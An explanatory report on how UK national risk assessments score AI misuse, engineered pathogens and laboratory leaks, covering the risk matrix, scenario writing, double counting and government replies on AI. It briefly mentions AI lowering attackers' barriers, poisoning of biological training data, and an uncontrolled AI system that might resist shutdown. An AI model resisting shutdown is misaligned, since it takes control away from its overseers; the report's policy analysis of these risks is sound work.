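# AI misuse, engineered pathogens and laboratory leaks in national risk assessments

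## What national risk assessments are and which threats are compared

A national risk assessment is a government's structured comparison of the serious dangers facing the country, usually by how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the United Kingdom's public list contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, including heatwaves, power failures, cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics. Rating such different dangers on common scales lets officials compare them and decide where preparation matters most.

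This approach suits floods and storms because they recur and past events have been recorded. It is harder to apply to the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the deliberate release of pathogens (organisms that cause disease), and the accidental escape of pathogens from laboratories that handle the most dangerous ones.

### What governments use them for

Governments use national risk assessments mainly for emergency planning. Officials cannot foresee every danger, so they look for consequences that many dangers share. *About the National Risk Register*, published by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates this work in the UK government, gives mass casualties, contaminated environments and disruption to critical services as examples. Officials then build capabilities to deal with those consequences whatever the cause, including national stockpiles and expert response teams. For river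 floods, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists temporary barriers, mobile pumps, more than 100 specialist rescue teams on standby and a target of three days' warning.

Assessment also guides spending. The first objective in the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) is to assess the country's resilience in order to "target interventions and resources". Local planning depends on assessment too, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main local responders, such as councils and emergency services, to assess the risk of emergencies in their own areas. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* is one result.

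The UK government writes its public National Risk Register mainly for emergency planners, businesses, charities and academics, and sends households to a separate website, Prepare, for advice. Ministers say they publish the register partly to open its scores to outside criticism.

### Who writes the assessment, and what stays secret

Each risk in the UK's national assessment has an owner, a department or other public body that estimates the risk's likelihood and impact. Hundreds of experts from government departments, the devolved governments, the intelligence agencies, industry and universities contribute evidence or challenge the results. The outside challenge matters because an owner often has to manage the risk it scores, and so has some stake in the result. The Cabinet Office counted 25,000 pieces of data in the full assessment it finished in autumn 2022.

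The UK government's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is classified and is used within government and by local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, local authorities and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each area. The National Risk Register (NRR) is its public version. The first register came out in 2008, but the government aligned its structure and content with the classified assessment only in 2023. Officials now reassess risks as evidence changes, and the latest public edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026. It covers acute risks, discrete events that call for an emergency response. A companion document, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, covers long-term conditions.

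Some of the NSRA stays secret for national security or commercial reasons. Officials judge the likelihood of an attack partly by how vulnerable its targets are, so publishing precise scores could help an attacker choose a target. The UK government therefore groups its most sensitive risks by theme and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material (CBRN attacks) are split into three groups by scale. Readers can see the average for "larger scale CBRN attacks" but cannot infer the government's score for a biological attack alone.

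The *SNRA 2011-15 CBRN risk assessment unclassified description*, part of a 2011 American national risk assessment, explains where the figures on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks come from, but officials have kept the likelihood and impact estimates secret.

### Likelihood, impact and the matrix

Before scoring a risk, UK officials define a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk once highly unlikely variations have been set aside. For river flooding, the scenario is a flood that strikes a large urban area at night after two weeks of rain. Water overtops the defences, many people have to leave their homes, and electricity and telecommunications fail for days or weeks. Recovery takes more than two years.

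Likelihood is the chance that this scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious acts because attackers' intentions and abilities can change quickly. The river flood scored 3 for likelihood in the 2025 register, which means a chance between 1% and 5%. That score applies only to the severe flood in the scenario, not to ordinary river floods, which are far more common.

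Impact is the scale of the harm. Officials score it from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. They combine these into one overall score. The flood scored 4. A 4 for deaths means 201 to 1,000 people, and a 4 for economic cost means billions of pounds.

| Score | Likelihood (chance of at least one occurrence in the period) | Overall impact |
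|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | above 25% | Catastrophic |

The two scores place the flood on the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Both scales are logarithmic. Each step up in likelihood means a chance roughly five times as high, so a small grid can hold both rare and fairly common dangers, but it sorts them only coarsely. In 2025 the river flood shared its cell with heatwaves, a failure of gas supply infrastructure and deliberate disruption of space systems, although the four risks call for quite different preparations.

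### The threats

A biological attack is the deliberate use of a pathogen, or a poison that a living thing produces, to cause harm. The standard example is the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, when letters carrying bacterial spores killed five people. In the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Preparedness*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, names those attacks as one source of American concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

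An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism whose traits someone has deliberately changed or designed. For example, a microbe that rarely makes people ill would become an engineered pathogen if a scientist altered it to cause serious disease. The term applies regardless of how the organism reaches the public. An attacker could release it, or it could escape from a laboratory that made it for defensive research.

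A laboratory release, often called a lab leak, is the accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. One could happen if a technician breathed in a virus at work, felt well and took a crowded train home.

High-containment laboratories operate at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the top two of the four levels defined in American guidance. Many other countries use similar levels. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease. Level 4 is for agents that have a high risk of airborne spread and no vaccine or treatment. Staff handle these agents in airtight rooms with filtered exhaust air. According to GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), 19 countries and Taiwan have level 4 laboratories, and four more countries are planning or building them.

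GAO's title refers to both biosafety, which is protection against accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity, which is protection against loss, theft and deliberate misuse. A laboratory needs both, and they require different measures. For example, an air filter can help prevent an accidental release, but it does not stop an employee from stealing a sample.

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. For example, a criminal with modest skills might use an AI system to launch a cyber attack. The UK government notes in its 2026 guide that AI can make such attacks faster and lower the barrier to entry. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with what other tools would have allowed. AI misuse does not include harm from an AI system acting outside human control, which can occur without anyone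 intending it.

### One pandemic, several possible causes

The events these definitions describe overlap. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, a progress report from July 2026, covers natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats together. A pandemic could begin with a virus that passes from animals to people, escapes from a laboratory or spreads from an attack, and hospitals would face much the same patients in each case.

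The routes can also overlap. The UK government points out that accidental release is a danger whether the research is peaceful or hostile, so a weapons programme could start an outbreak that its scientists did not intend. AI can also affect more than one route. The same progress report links advances in AI and other biological technologies to cheaper access to the skills for high-risk research, and forecasts both more accidental misuse and new openings for hostile actors. AI may also reduce the harm. The report credits a Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI.

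Sometimes nobody can establish the cause of an outbreak even afterwards. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, summarises an essay in which the biosecurity specialist Robert Kadlec argues that COVID-19 began with a laboratory escape and was therefore a security problem connected to a state. Many scientists favour a natural spillover from animals, and the dispute remains open. It directly affects risk scores, because an analyst who counts COVID-19 as a laboratory release will estimate a much higher rate of catastrophic leaks than one who counts it as natural.

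The overlap does little harm to response planning, because beds, tests and vaccines are useful whatever the origin of an outbreak. The UK government says it wants a basis for planning that does not depend on causes. The overlap is a bigger problem for prevention. Better laboratory ventilation, counter-terrorism work and safeguards on AI systems each act on a different route, so a government choosing between them has to know how much of the danger each route contributes.

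Separate entries for each route can distort the ranking. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a pandemic of a given size has a 3% chance of arising naturally within five years, a 3% chance of arising from a laboratory accident and a 3% chance of arising from an attack, each independent of the others. Each route scores 3 for likelihood, but the chance of at least one such pandemic is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%, which scores 4. Splitting the risk by cause therefore lowers its score by one band, even though the total risk is unchanged. Separate entries can also overstate the risk. If the pandemic entry already includes every origin, and the laboratory and attack entries include the worst pandemics they could cause, the assessment counts some of the same deaths twice.

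The different time periods also make the scores harder to compare. At a constant rate, a 4% chance over two years equals a chance of about 9.7% over five. An attack assessed over two years and an equally frequent accident assessed over five could therefore score 3 and 4 respectively.

AI misuse is even harder to place in a risk assessment, because it may have no separate event to score. If AI assistance makes a biological attack more likely, that increase belongs in the attack's likelihood score. A separate AI entry would count the same attack twice, but without one, readers cannot tell how much of the attack's score comes from AI.

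### The steps of an assessment

The UK's assessors work through five steps, and each depends on the one before.

1. Entry. Officials decide which dangers to assess. In internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, departments and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office unit in charge, agree the list before any scoring begins. The guidance names two obstacles to assessment: a description that is too specific, and too little evidence. A danger that fails to get onto the list receives no score, however serious it may be.

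2. Scenario. The risk owner writes the reasonable worst case. The guidance asks for something "challenging yet plausible", with enough detail for others to plan from.

3. Likelihood. The owner estimates the chance of that scenario within the set period. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies a similar method to health hazards, keeps the same order: assessors draft the scenario first and only then ask how likely it is.

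4. Impact. The owner scores the harm that the scenario would do on each dimension, and outside experts look for gaps and inconsistencies.

5. Ranking. Officials plot the two scores on the matrix and pick out the most significant risks. Dangers in the same cell have no order among themselves, so any choice between them has to rest on something other than the scores.

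## Which threats get an entry of their own

Before UK officials assess a risk, they decide whether it is acute or chronic. Only acute risks, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack, get scores and a place on the matrix. The government describes chronic risks, such as climate change, as gradually eroding the economy, security or way of life. These go into the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has no scores or matrix.

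Pandemics, biological attacks and laboratory releases are acute risks. The UK register has listed AI as a chronic risk since 2023, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*. Engineered pathogens fall under both headings, because a deliberate or accidental release would be an acute event, while the spread of the technology for making them is a chronic risk.

This sorting affects how a risk is treated later. The UK government used likelihood and impact scores to draw up its 2026 list of the country's most significant risks. The list includes pandemics and CBRN attacks. AI has no scores, so it could not be included, however dangerous officials thought it was.

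It also affects who has to prepare. The Cabinet Office assigns each acute risk to a lead government department, which must score the risk and make sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery exist. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* names no lead department.

Officials also update their assessments of acute risks more often, on a rolling basis. Ministers have promised a new *Chronic Risks Analysis* only before the end of the current Parliament, which can run until 2029. A gap of up to four years between editions may matter little for climate change, where trends run over decades, but AI systems can change a great deal in that time.

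None of the entries that the Cabinet Office lists as new in the 2026 register is specific to AI. They cover digital resilience failure, disruption to data infrastructure, cyber attacks on critical national infrastructure, interference in the democratic process, disruption to the criminal justice system and damage to the gas transmission network. The accompanying guide introduces three of them under the heading "technology and AI", but one is about a widespread IT failure like that of July 2024 and the other two are about data infrastructure. The guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

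### AI and engineering biology in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published the analysis in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, from foodborne disease to the dominance of global technology companies. The UK government says it did not score them because assessments based on probability work less well for systemic and enduring risks. This is reasonable for a danger already under way. Antibiotic-resistant infections occur all the time, so the chance of at least one in the next five years is 100%, which would not help planners.

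Officials used a different method for these risks. They reviewed published evidence, asked experts to challenge it, and explored possible futures through workshops and existing government scenarios. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to interact. Each risk has a few pages of description, with examples of vulnerabilities and countermeasures, an outlook and a diagram of links to other risks.

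The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It covers harms including biased decisions, loss of privacy, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, cyber attacks, job losses and higher energy use. Officials think that in the short term AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, and that easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, could strengthen less sophisticated attackers. Their longer-term concerns are about employment and an AI arms race between countries. They give no dates for either period.

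In the AI entry, biological weapons appear only in the diagram at the end, where a line joins AI to CBRN attack with a note that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". The entry does not discuss how this could happen, how soon or how much difference it would make.

Officials are more direct in the entry on engineering biology, which is the design and construction of biological parts and systems. They warn that accidental or intentional release of engineered organisms could harm people, animals, plants and ecosystems. They attribute the growing risk of misuse to cheaper tools, open-source resources, do-it-yourself biology platforms and large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Their short-term possibilities include malicious actors combining AI with engineering biology to create weapons. The longer-term possibilities are milder and include fake medicines and bioengineered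 products made at home.

However, the diagram for engineering biology links only to other chronic risks, not to CBRN attack, pandemics or laboratory release. The government presents the diagrams as examples, so officials may see connections that this one leaves out. Still, a planner who starts from this entry will find no link to the acute risks for which an engineered pathogen matters most.

Officials also mention the use of AI to engineer plant diseases in the entry on plant pests, and the use of AI to make pathogens more dangerous in the entry on human biological data. AI-designed pathogens therefore appear in at least four entries, none of which has a likelihood or impact score. The figures in the AI and engineering biology entries mostly describe the size of the two fields and the government's response. For example, officials put the global biotechnology market at $1.55 trillion in 2023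 and government spending on biological security at more than £1.5 billion a year, but neither figure helps a reader compare the danger with that of a flood.

### How AI enters the acute scores

AI can still affect the matrix indirectly. The 2026 guide requires the owners of acute risks to show, at every update of the NSRA and the NRR, how chronic risks appear in those events, interact with them and make them worse. The government names AI as one of the chronic risks they must consider, so the owner of a CBRN attack entry has to assess whether AI makes that attack more likely or more harmful. Any change goes into the attack's own score.

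Cyber attacks are the clearest example. No entry is called "AI cyber attack", even though, according to the guide, AI speeds up these attacks and makes them easier to carry out by automating their launch. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure* (2023) has nine linked entries, which officials sorted by the system under attack rather than by the attacker's tools. They include electricity, civil nuclear sites, transport, health and social care, and a retail bank.

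The 2026 additions follow the same pattern and cover attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the water scenario, in which an attacker gets into a water company's operating technology and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months. Officials put the chance at 5–25% and rate the impact as moderate, a rating that allows for up to 200 deaths.

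An attacker who used AI would do the same damage to the same pumps and valves. AI would mainly affect how many people could carry out the attack and how quickly, which belongs in the likelihood score. It could also raise the impact, for instance by letting one group attack several water companies at once. The existing entry can cover either change, and the water industry does not need a second plan for attacks that use AI.

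Officials have a good deal of evidence for judging cyber attacks. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a 2026 lecture reported by Computer Weekly that the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on that infrastructure over the past year. States already employ skilled attackers, so reducing the skill needed for an attack probably matters more for those behind the remaining quarter, while faster attacks help both groups.

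The NCSC also expects attackers to be using AI against known weaknesses by 2028. Officials assess malicious risks over two years, so much of this change falls within the period the 2026 scores cover. The owners of the cyber entries therefore have to deal with AI now, even if the government classes it as a long-term challenge.

Another source of evidence is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a technology minister's written answer to Parliament, lists the institute's priorities as cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks, and autonomous AI capabilities. The institute's tests can show what an AI system is able to do, but a likelihood score also depends on how many attackers want to use that ability and how well their targets defend themselves, which the tests cannot measure.

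The owner of a biological attack entry has to follow the same rule with far less evidence. There is no monthly count of attacks from which to detect a trend, and the evidence on how much AI helps an attacker is contested.

### The AI risk register and the Biological Security Strategy

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps a separate register of AI risks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next NRR would include scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to the DSIT register. He said it covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and confirmed that it includes loss of control.

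Jarvis gave no scores and did not explain how DSIT assesses the risks, so it is unclear whether an official could compare a danger on DSIT's list with a flood or a pandemic. On the same day as the question to the Cabinet Office, DSIT received one about its own assessment of the risks from advanced AI. Narayan replied in March and described the AI Security Institute and the National Security Strategy, but did not mention the register.

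The UK government treats AI differently in its biological security work. Its July 2026 progress report on the UK Biological Security Strategy sorts threats by origin into natural, accidental and deliberate, and discusses AI separately as one of several technologies that affect them. The others include DNA synthesis (making genetic material to order) and robotic laboratories that run experiments automatically. Officials warn that these technologies are developing faster than policy can adapt, leaving gaps in oversight and preparedness.

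Officials also identify AI-related dangers besides chatbots advising terrorists. As more research moves to automated laboratories, an attacker could tamper with equipment remotely. Someone could also corrupt the biological data used to train AI systems, which is known as data poisoning. Guarding the laboratory entrance would not prevent either attack. In the longer term, officials mention mirror biology, the creation of organisms from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, which they say could be dangerous.

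In the report, the government also committed to spending the following year examining options for legislation on "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities", meaning capabilities that can serve both medicine and weapons. It also planned to decide in that year whether its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA should have a basis in law. Screening could stop a dangerous order whether or not the customer had used AI, so it is useful even if officials have misjudged the effect of AI.

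The Cabinet Office's update on the Resilience Action Plan, published the same day, describes the threat from AI differently. It lists AI among longer-term challenges, as a danger to the economy, jobs and social trust. The passage mentions cyber attacks and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), but not biological weapons.

### Three ways to class AI misuse

These documents differ on what AI misuse is. Officials could class it as an event, as a factor that raises other risks or as a background condition. An AI-assisted biological attack is a useful test because biological attacks are a familiar kind of emergency, but AI assistance is new.

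One option is to give AI-assisted biological attack its own entry in the register, with its own scenario, scores and lead department. The advantage is that someone would have to write a plan for it. But the same deaths would be counted in both this entry and the CBRN entries, and it would be difficult to decide which attacks belong in the new entry.

Suppose ten groups carry out biological attacks. Eight use an AI system at some point, but only two would have failed without it. An entry for attacks that involve AI would cover all eight. As AI became an ordinary office tool, this entry would eventually grow to include almost everything in the CBRN entries, even if AI made no attack more likely. An entry for attacks that AI made possible would cover only two. That is the number that matters for policy, but investigators could rarely identify those two attacks because they would need to know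 what the attackers could have done without AI.

Officials could avoid double counting by removing AI-assisted attacks from the CBRN entries, but those entries would then understate the danger that hospitals and the police have to prepare for.

A national risk assessment can treat AI misuse as a factor that raises other risks. The attack stays in the CBRN entries, whose owner adjusts the likelihood or impact to allow for AI, so each attack is counted once. Hospitals can use the same plan whether the attacker learned from a textbook or an AI system. The 2026 rule on chronic risks takes this approach.

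Its main weakness is that the department that scores the attack and is responsible for that risk may have no authority over AI developers, which another department deals with. Under the Biological Security Strategy, DSIT leads on responsible innovation, including the work on AI and biology, while the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a cross-government unit, is responsible for preventing states and terrorists from obtaining biological weapons. Each has a clear task, but if AI safeguards fail and an attack becomes more likely as a result, it is not obvious which of them has to notice and act.

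A second weakness is that owners can miss the effect of AI when they consider it one entry at a time. Suppose ten independent kinds of attack each have a 6% chance of happening within two years, and AI doubles each chance to 12%. All ten still score 4 for likelihood, because that band runs from 5% to 25%, so none of them moves on the matrix. But the chance of at least one attack rises from about 46% to 72%, and someone has to look across all the entries to see that increase.

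Owners may also make inconsistent assumptions about AI. One might expect it to turn thousands of amateurs into capable attackers by 2028, while another assumes it will save experts a little time. Expert panels can challenge each score, but a shared estimate of what AI can do would make the scores easier to compare.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* treats AI as a condition under which other dangers develop. This works for effects that build up gradually and would not call for an emergency response on any single day, such as lower trust in the news or a shrinking market for clerical work. It works poorly for a biological attack, because a planner cannot work out from one line in a diagram how many hospital beds to prepare or how urgently to act.

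The UK now classes AI as a condition and also treats it as a factor. For an AI-assisted biological attack, this combination is better than a separate entry because the emergency is the same with or without AI. But it works only if someone is responsible for estimating AI's effect across all the acute risks and pressing for action when the estimate rises. DSIT looks like the natural candidate, since it already has an AI risk register and the AI Security Institute.

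### The case for a separate entry, and the government's reply

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that studies extreme risks, has pressed the government on this since 2023. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) objected that the register left AI out of its acute risks, even though the government recognised that AI risks could be acute as well as chronic. Its examples of sudden harm were AI worsening accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation.

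These examples show that AI can contribute to emergencies, but not that it needs its own entry, because in each case AI worsens a danger that could be assessed under another name. CLTR makes a better argument in the same response, where it asks the government to assign every risk to a named department or team, especially risks that cut across several departments. An entry in the register is one way to achieve this, since every entry has an owner. CLTR also wanted the assessment of chronic risks to look 15 to 25 years ahead and to include extreme risks. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published two years later, discusses the longer term without setting a period.

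CLTR returned to the subject in September 2025 with a report on how well the UK is prepared for security incidents involving AI. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the report warns that the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors, is growing as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used.

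A separate entry could help most with preparation. After an AI-assisted attack, officials might need an AI company to close the attacker's account, hand over records of what the system had told the attacker and check whether other users were asking for the same help. Planners would have no reason to include these steps in a plan for an ordinary biological attack. If the attacker had run a downloaded model on their own computer, there might be no account to close, and officials would need a different plan. A separate entry would force a department to work through such cases in advance, but so would a short annex to the existing CBRN plans, which would avoid scoring the same attack twice.

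The case for a separate entry is stronger when no existing entry covers the emergency. An AI system acting outside human control is not a terrorist attack, and it may not resemble an ordinary IT failure if it resists attempts to shut it down, so no department can add it to the score of a familiar event. The MP's question in February 2026 was about this danger rather than misuse.

Jarvis neither accepted nor rejected the request. He replied that the government keeps all risks in the NRR under review, so that it contains the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparation. He added that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI, and that DSIT's register includes loss of control.

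This is a fair answer for AI misuse, which can factor into the scores for cyber and CBRN attacks. It is weaker for loss of control, which the AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not discuss. Of the three documents Jarvis mentioned, DSIT's register is the only one he said includes that danger. He did not explain why such a scenario would be unsuitable for the NRR, or say whether local resilience forums can see DSIT's version.

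A change in method may avoid the dispute over misuse. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how the NSRA works, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to apply the results from 2027. The owner of a biological attack entry could then describe one attacker with help from AI and one without, and estimate the chance of each. Officials would see how much AI adds to the danger, and the attack would still appear only once in the ranking.

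## How the scenario is written, and where the UK places pandemic, attack and laboratory release

Most entries in the UK register currently have only one scenario. The likelihood and impact scores describe that scenario alone, so the choice of scenario determines much of the result. From 2027 the UK may assess several scenarios for each risk.

Suppose a certain kind of accident has a 2% chance of killing about 20 people within five years and a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000. If impact is judged by deaths alone, an owner who describes the smaller accident would score it 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, while an owner who describes the larger one would score it 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Both owners would describe the same danger accurately but place it in very different parts of the matrix.

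### How officials choose and review a scenario

Owners have to leave out highly unlikely variations of a risk, but the government has not published a figure for "highly unlikely" in this context. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) includes the yardstick that intelligence analysts use for such phrases, which defines "highly unlikely" as a chance of 5–25%. The phrase must mean something much rarer in the definition of a scenario, since at least a dozen scenarios in that register have a chance below 0.2%. Owners and the experts they consult therefore have to decide case by case which variations are too unlikely to include.

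The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) comes from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which deals with infectious disease and other health hazards. To write its scenarios, analysts began with "drivers", the forces that shape how a risk develops, such as medical technology and people's behaviour. They then made assumptions about how each driver would change over the next five years to produce a severe case, which requires pessimistic assumptions about the most important drivers. In the measles scenario, for example, fewer children receive their routine vaccinations.

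Experts review the result. For the assessment behind the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023), officials set up some review groups by theme, including one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and others to follow one kind of impact, such as disruption to essential services, across many risks. A group that follows one impact is well placed to notice if two departments have counted hospital patients differently. In 2025 ministers said they had also brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments.

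According to the government, reviewers supplement the evidence, identify uncertainty, help to resolve inconsistent impact scores and point out long-term trends. The published list of their tasks does not include checking whether the owner has picked the right scenario. Reviewers may raise this anyway, but it should be on the list because a consistent impact score is of little use if it is for the wrong event.

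Officials also rate their confidence in each score. They consider how good the evidence is, how much depends on assumptions and whether outside events could change the assessment. On the chart for an individual risk, lines extending from the plotted point show how uncertain officials are about the chosen scenario, but they do not cover the scenarios that the owner left out.

### The pandemic scenario

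In the pandemic entry, the Cabinet Office assumes that a new pathogen spreads around the world, half the UK population falls ill and the emergency lasts at least nine months. It also assumes that 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and that 2.5% of cases are fatal. In a population of 67 million, this means 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and about 840,000 deaths, which matches the totals the UK government uses in its pandemic planning.

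Officials call this pandemic "unmitigated" because the figures leave out the effect of vaccines, distancing and other countermeasures. They show the demand hospitals would face if those measures failed or came too late. For comparison, UKHSA puts UK deaths in the first six months of COVID-19 at about 51,000, and the government restricted daily life for much of that time.

UKHSA adapted the scenario for its own assessment and added detail. In its version, a quarter of hospital patients need the highest level of critical care, which would be about 335,000 people. The pandemic comes in several waves over two years and costs the economy £1.9 trillion, and children lose 270 million school days.

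In 2026 the UK government rated the impact of such a pandemic as catastrophic and put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. It noted that the share of people falling ill could be higher or lower than 50%. Officials have not published the calculation behind the likelihood, but it can be roughly checked against the frequency of past pandemics. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the last 100 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is about 18%. Most of those pandemics were far milder than the scenario, so the chance of one as severe as the scenario should be lower, though new coronaviruses and other pathogens add to it.

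Natural pandemics alone could therefore account for the published band. The band does not show whether officials added anything for pandemics that begin with a laboratory accident or an attack.

### From influenza to an unknown pathogen

The government used to plan for a pandemic of one disease, influenza. An older classified entry that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public covers only that disease. In its scenario, up to half the population shows symptoms and up to 750,000 people die.

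Officials expected any new respiratory pathogen to behave much like influenza, spreading quickly between people in close contact, with few easy countermeasures at first. They therefore thought a plan for pandemic influenza would cover much of what other respiratory diseases required.

This argument is fair for hospital beds, staff absence and school closures, but much weaker for medicines. The UK stockpiles antiviral drugs for influenza, but in early 2020 doctors had no proven antiviral or vaccine for the new coronavirus. Planners who had worked only from the influenza scenario had less reason to ask what they would do without either.

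In its Module 1 report, published in July 2024, the Inquiry criticised the government for planning around a single scenario, pandemic influenza. It recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios.

By then the government had already replaced influenza with a more generic pandemic in the 2023 register, citing the lessons of COVID-19. A later classified entry, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes a new pathogen that could be a virus, a bacterium or a fungus, with no assumed route of transmission. The Cabinet Office is less clear in its public description, calling the pandemic "respiratory" but its route of transmission "unassumed".

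Officials stopped naming influenza in the scenario but kept roughly the harm they had expected from it. In a population of about 60 million, 750,000 deaths among 30 million sick people is a fatality rate of 2.5%, the same as in the current scenario. Both engineered and natural pathogens could be deadlier than that.

The UK government formally responded to the Inquiry in January 2025. In a later update, it listed the revised register alongside new guidance on crisis management and on scientific advice in emergencies. In the 2025 register, ministers promised to use "multiple and varied scenarios" when assessing impact. Pandemic planners now consider five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes.

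Despite the promised variety, the matrix in 2026 still has only one entry for pandemic, compared with three for flooding and four for animal disease. The government plots extra scenarios for a risk, marked with letters, when they would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. By that test, pandemic should probably have more than one entry, because masks and better ventilation would help against an airborne virus but would do little against one carried by mosquitoes.

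### The laboratory scenario

The Cabinet Office's *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen* still uses an influenza-type pathogen, which escapes from a laboratory in the UK. The infection spreads through close contact and takes several days to appear. Some people die and others need hospital treatment. The incident lasts several weeks, until officials have traced and treated all contacts.

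Officials keep the outbreak small through four assumptions:

- Health authorities identify and contain it quickly.
- Laboratory regulation makes the pathogen easy to identify.
- Antiviral drugs work against it and are available immediately.
- The outbreak stays mainly local and does not become an epidemic.

The last assumption rules out a leak that starts a pandemic, and does so before anyone has estimated how likely or harmful such a leak would be. The other three help explain why the outbreak stays local, and any of them could prove wrong. Officials caution that the speed of spread depends on how transmissible the virus is, how soon somebody notices the outbreak and whether antivirals work. They also say that the effects on human welfare are hard to estimate with confidence.

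Officials leave countermeasures out of the pandemic scenario but assume that countermeasures succeed in the laboratory scenario. Some of the gap between the two impact scores therefore comes from the assumed response rather than the pathogen. If officials had written a laboratory scenario with the same influenza-type virus and no countermeasures, it could have looked much like the start of their pandemic scenario.

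Influenza is a reasonable choice for testing contact tracing because it spreads more easily between people than many of the deadlier pathogens that laboratories study. But officials also assume that working antivirals exist, and biosafety level 4 laboratories handle pathogens that have no treatment. The scenario therefore does not help planners prepare for an accident at one of those laboratories.

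The government can still defend its choice of a local outbreak as the laboratory release scenario. Officials think it more likely that the exposed worker would report the accident, receive treatment and recover without infecting anyone, so an outbreak with deaths and weeks of contact tracing is already a bad case. Covering a pandemic caused by a leak under the pandemic entry also avoids counting it twice.

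Officials have not stated in the published scenarios that the pandemic score includes laboratory leaks. If it does, nobody outside government can see how much leaks contribute to it. If it does not, the register has no score for a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident.

UKHSA handled a similar problem better in its avian influenza scenario, which describes an outbreak of 2,000 human cases and 500 deaths that authorities bring under control within six months. A note refers readers to the pandemic influenza scenario for what would happen if the outbreak became a pandemic. With a similar one-sentence note in the laboratory entry, laboratory regulators and local planners would know that a release could be worse than the register's worst case.

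The entry is also limited to British laboratories. A virus that escaped abroad and reached the UK with travellers would not fit it, however many people fell ill, and could only come under an entry for a pandemic or an infectious disease outbreak. This gap is becoming more important. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) warns that the risk of accidental release is growing as high-containment laboratories and research on dangerous pathogens become more common, particularly where staff do not follow proper safety procedures.

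### The attack scenarios

The government publishes less about each CBRN attack scenario, and it gives only average scores for the three groups.

The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* describes two kinds of biological attack: a small, targeted release of an agent and a widespread release that could have catastrophic effects. It does not name the agent, estimate the number of victims or specify whether the disease spreads from person to person.

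The page's title is misleading, because the text also covers the largest attacks, including a nuclear event with catastrophic effects on the whole country. The "limited" impact score for smaller-scale attacks does not apply to everything the page describes. The biological scenarios range from small to very large, so they probably contribute to more than one of the three averages, but officials have not published which scenarios belong to which group.

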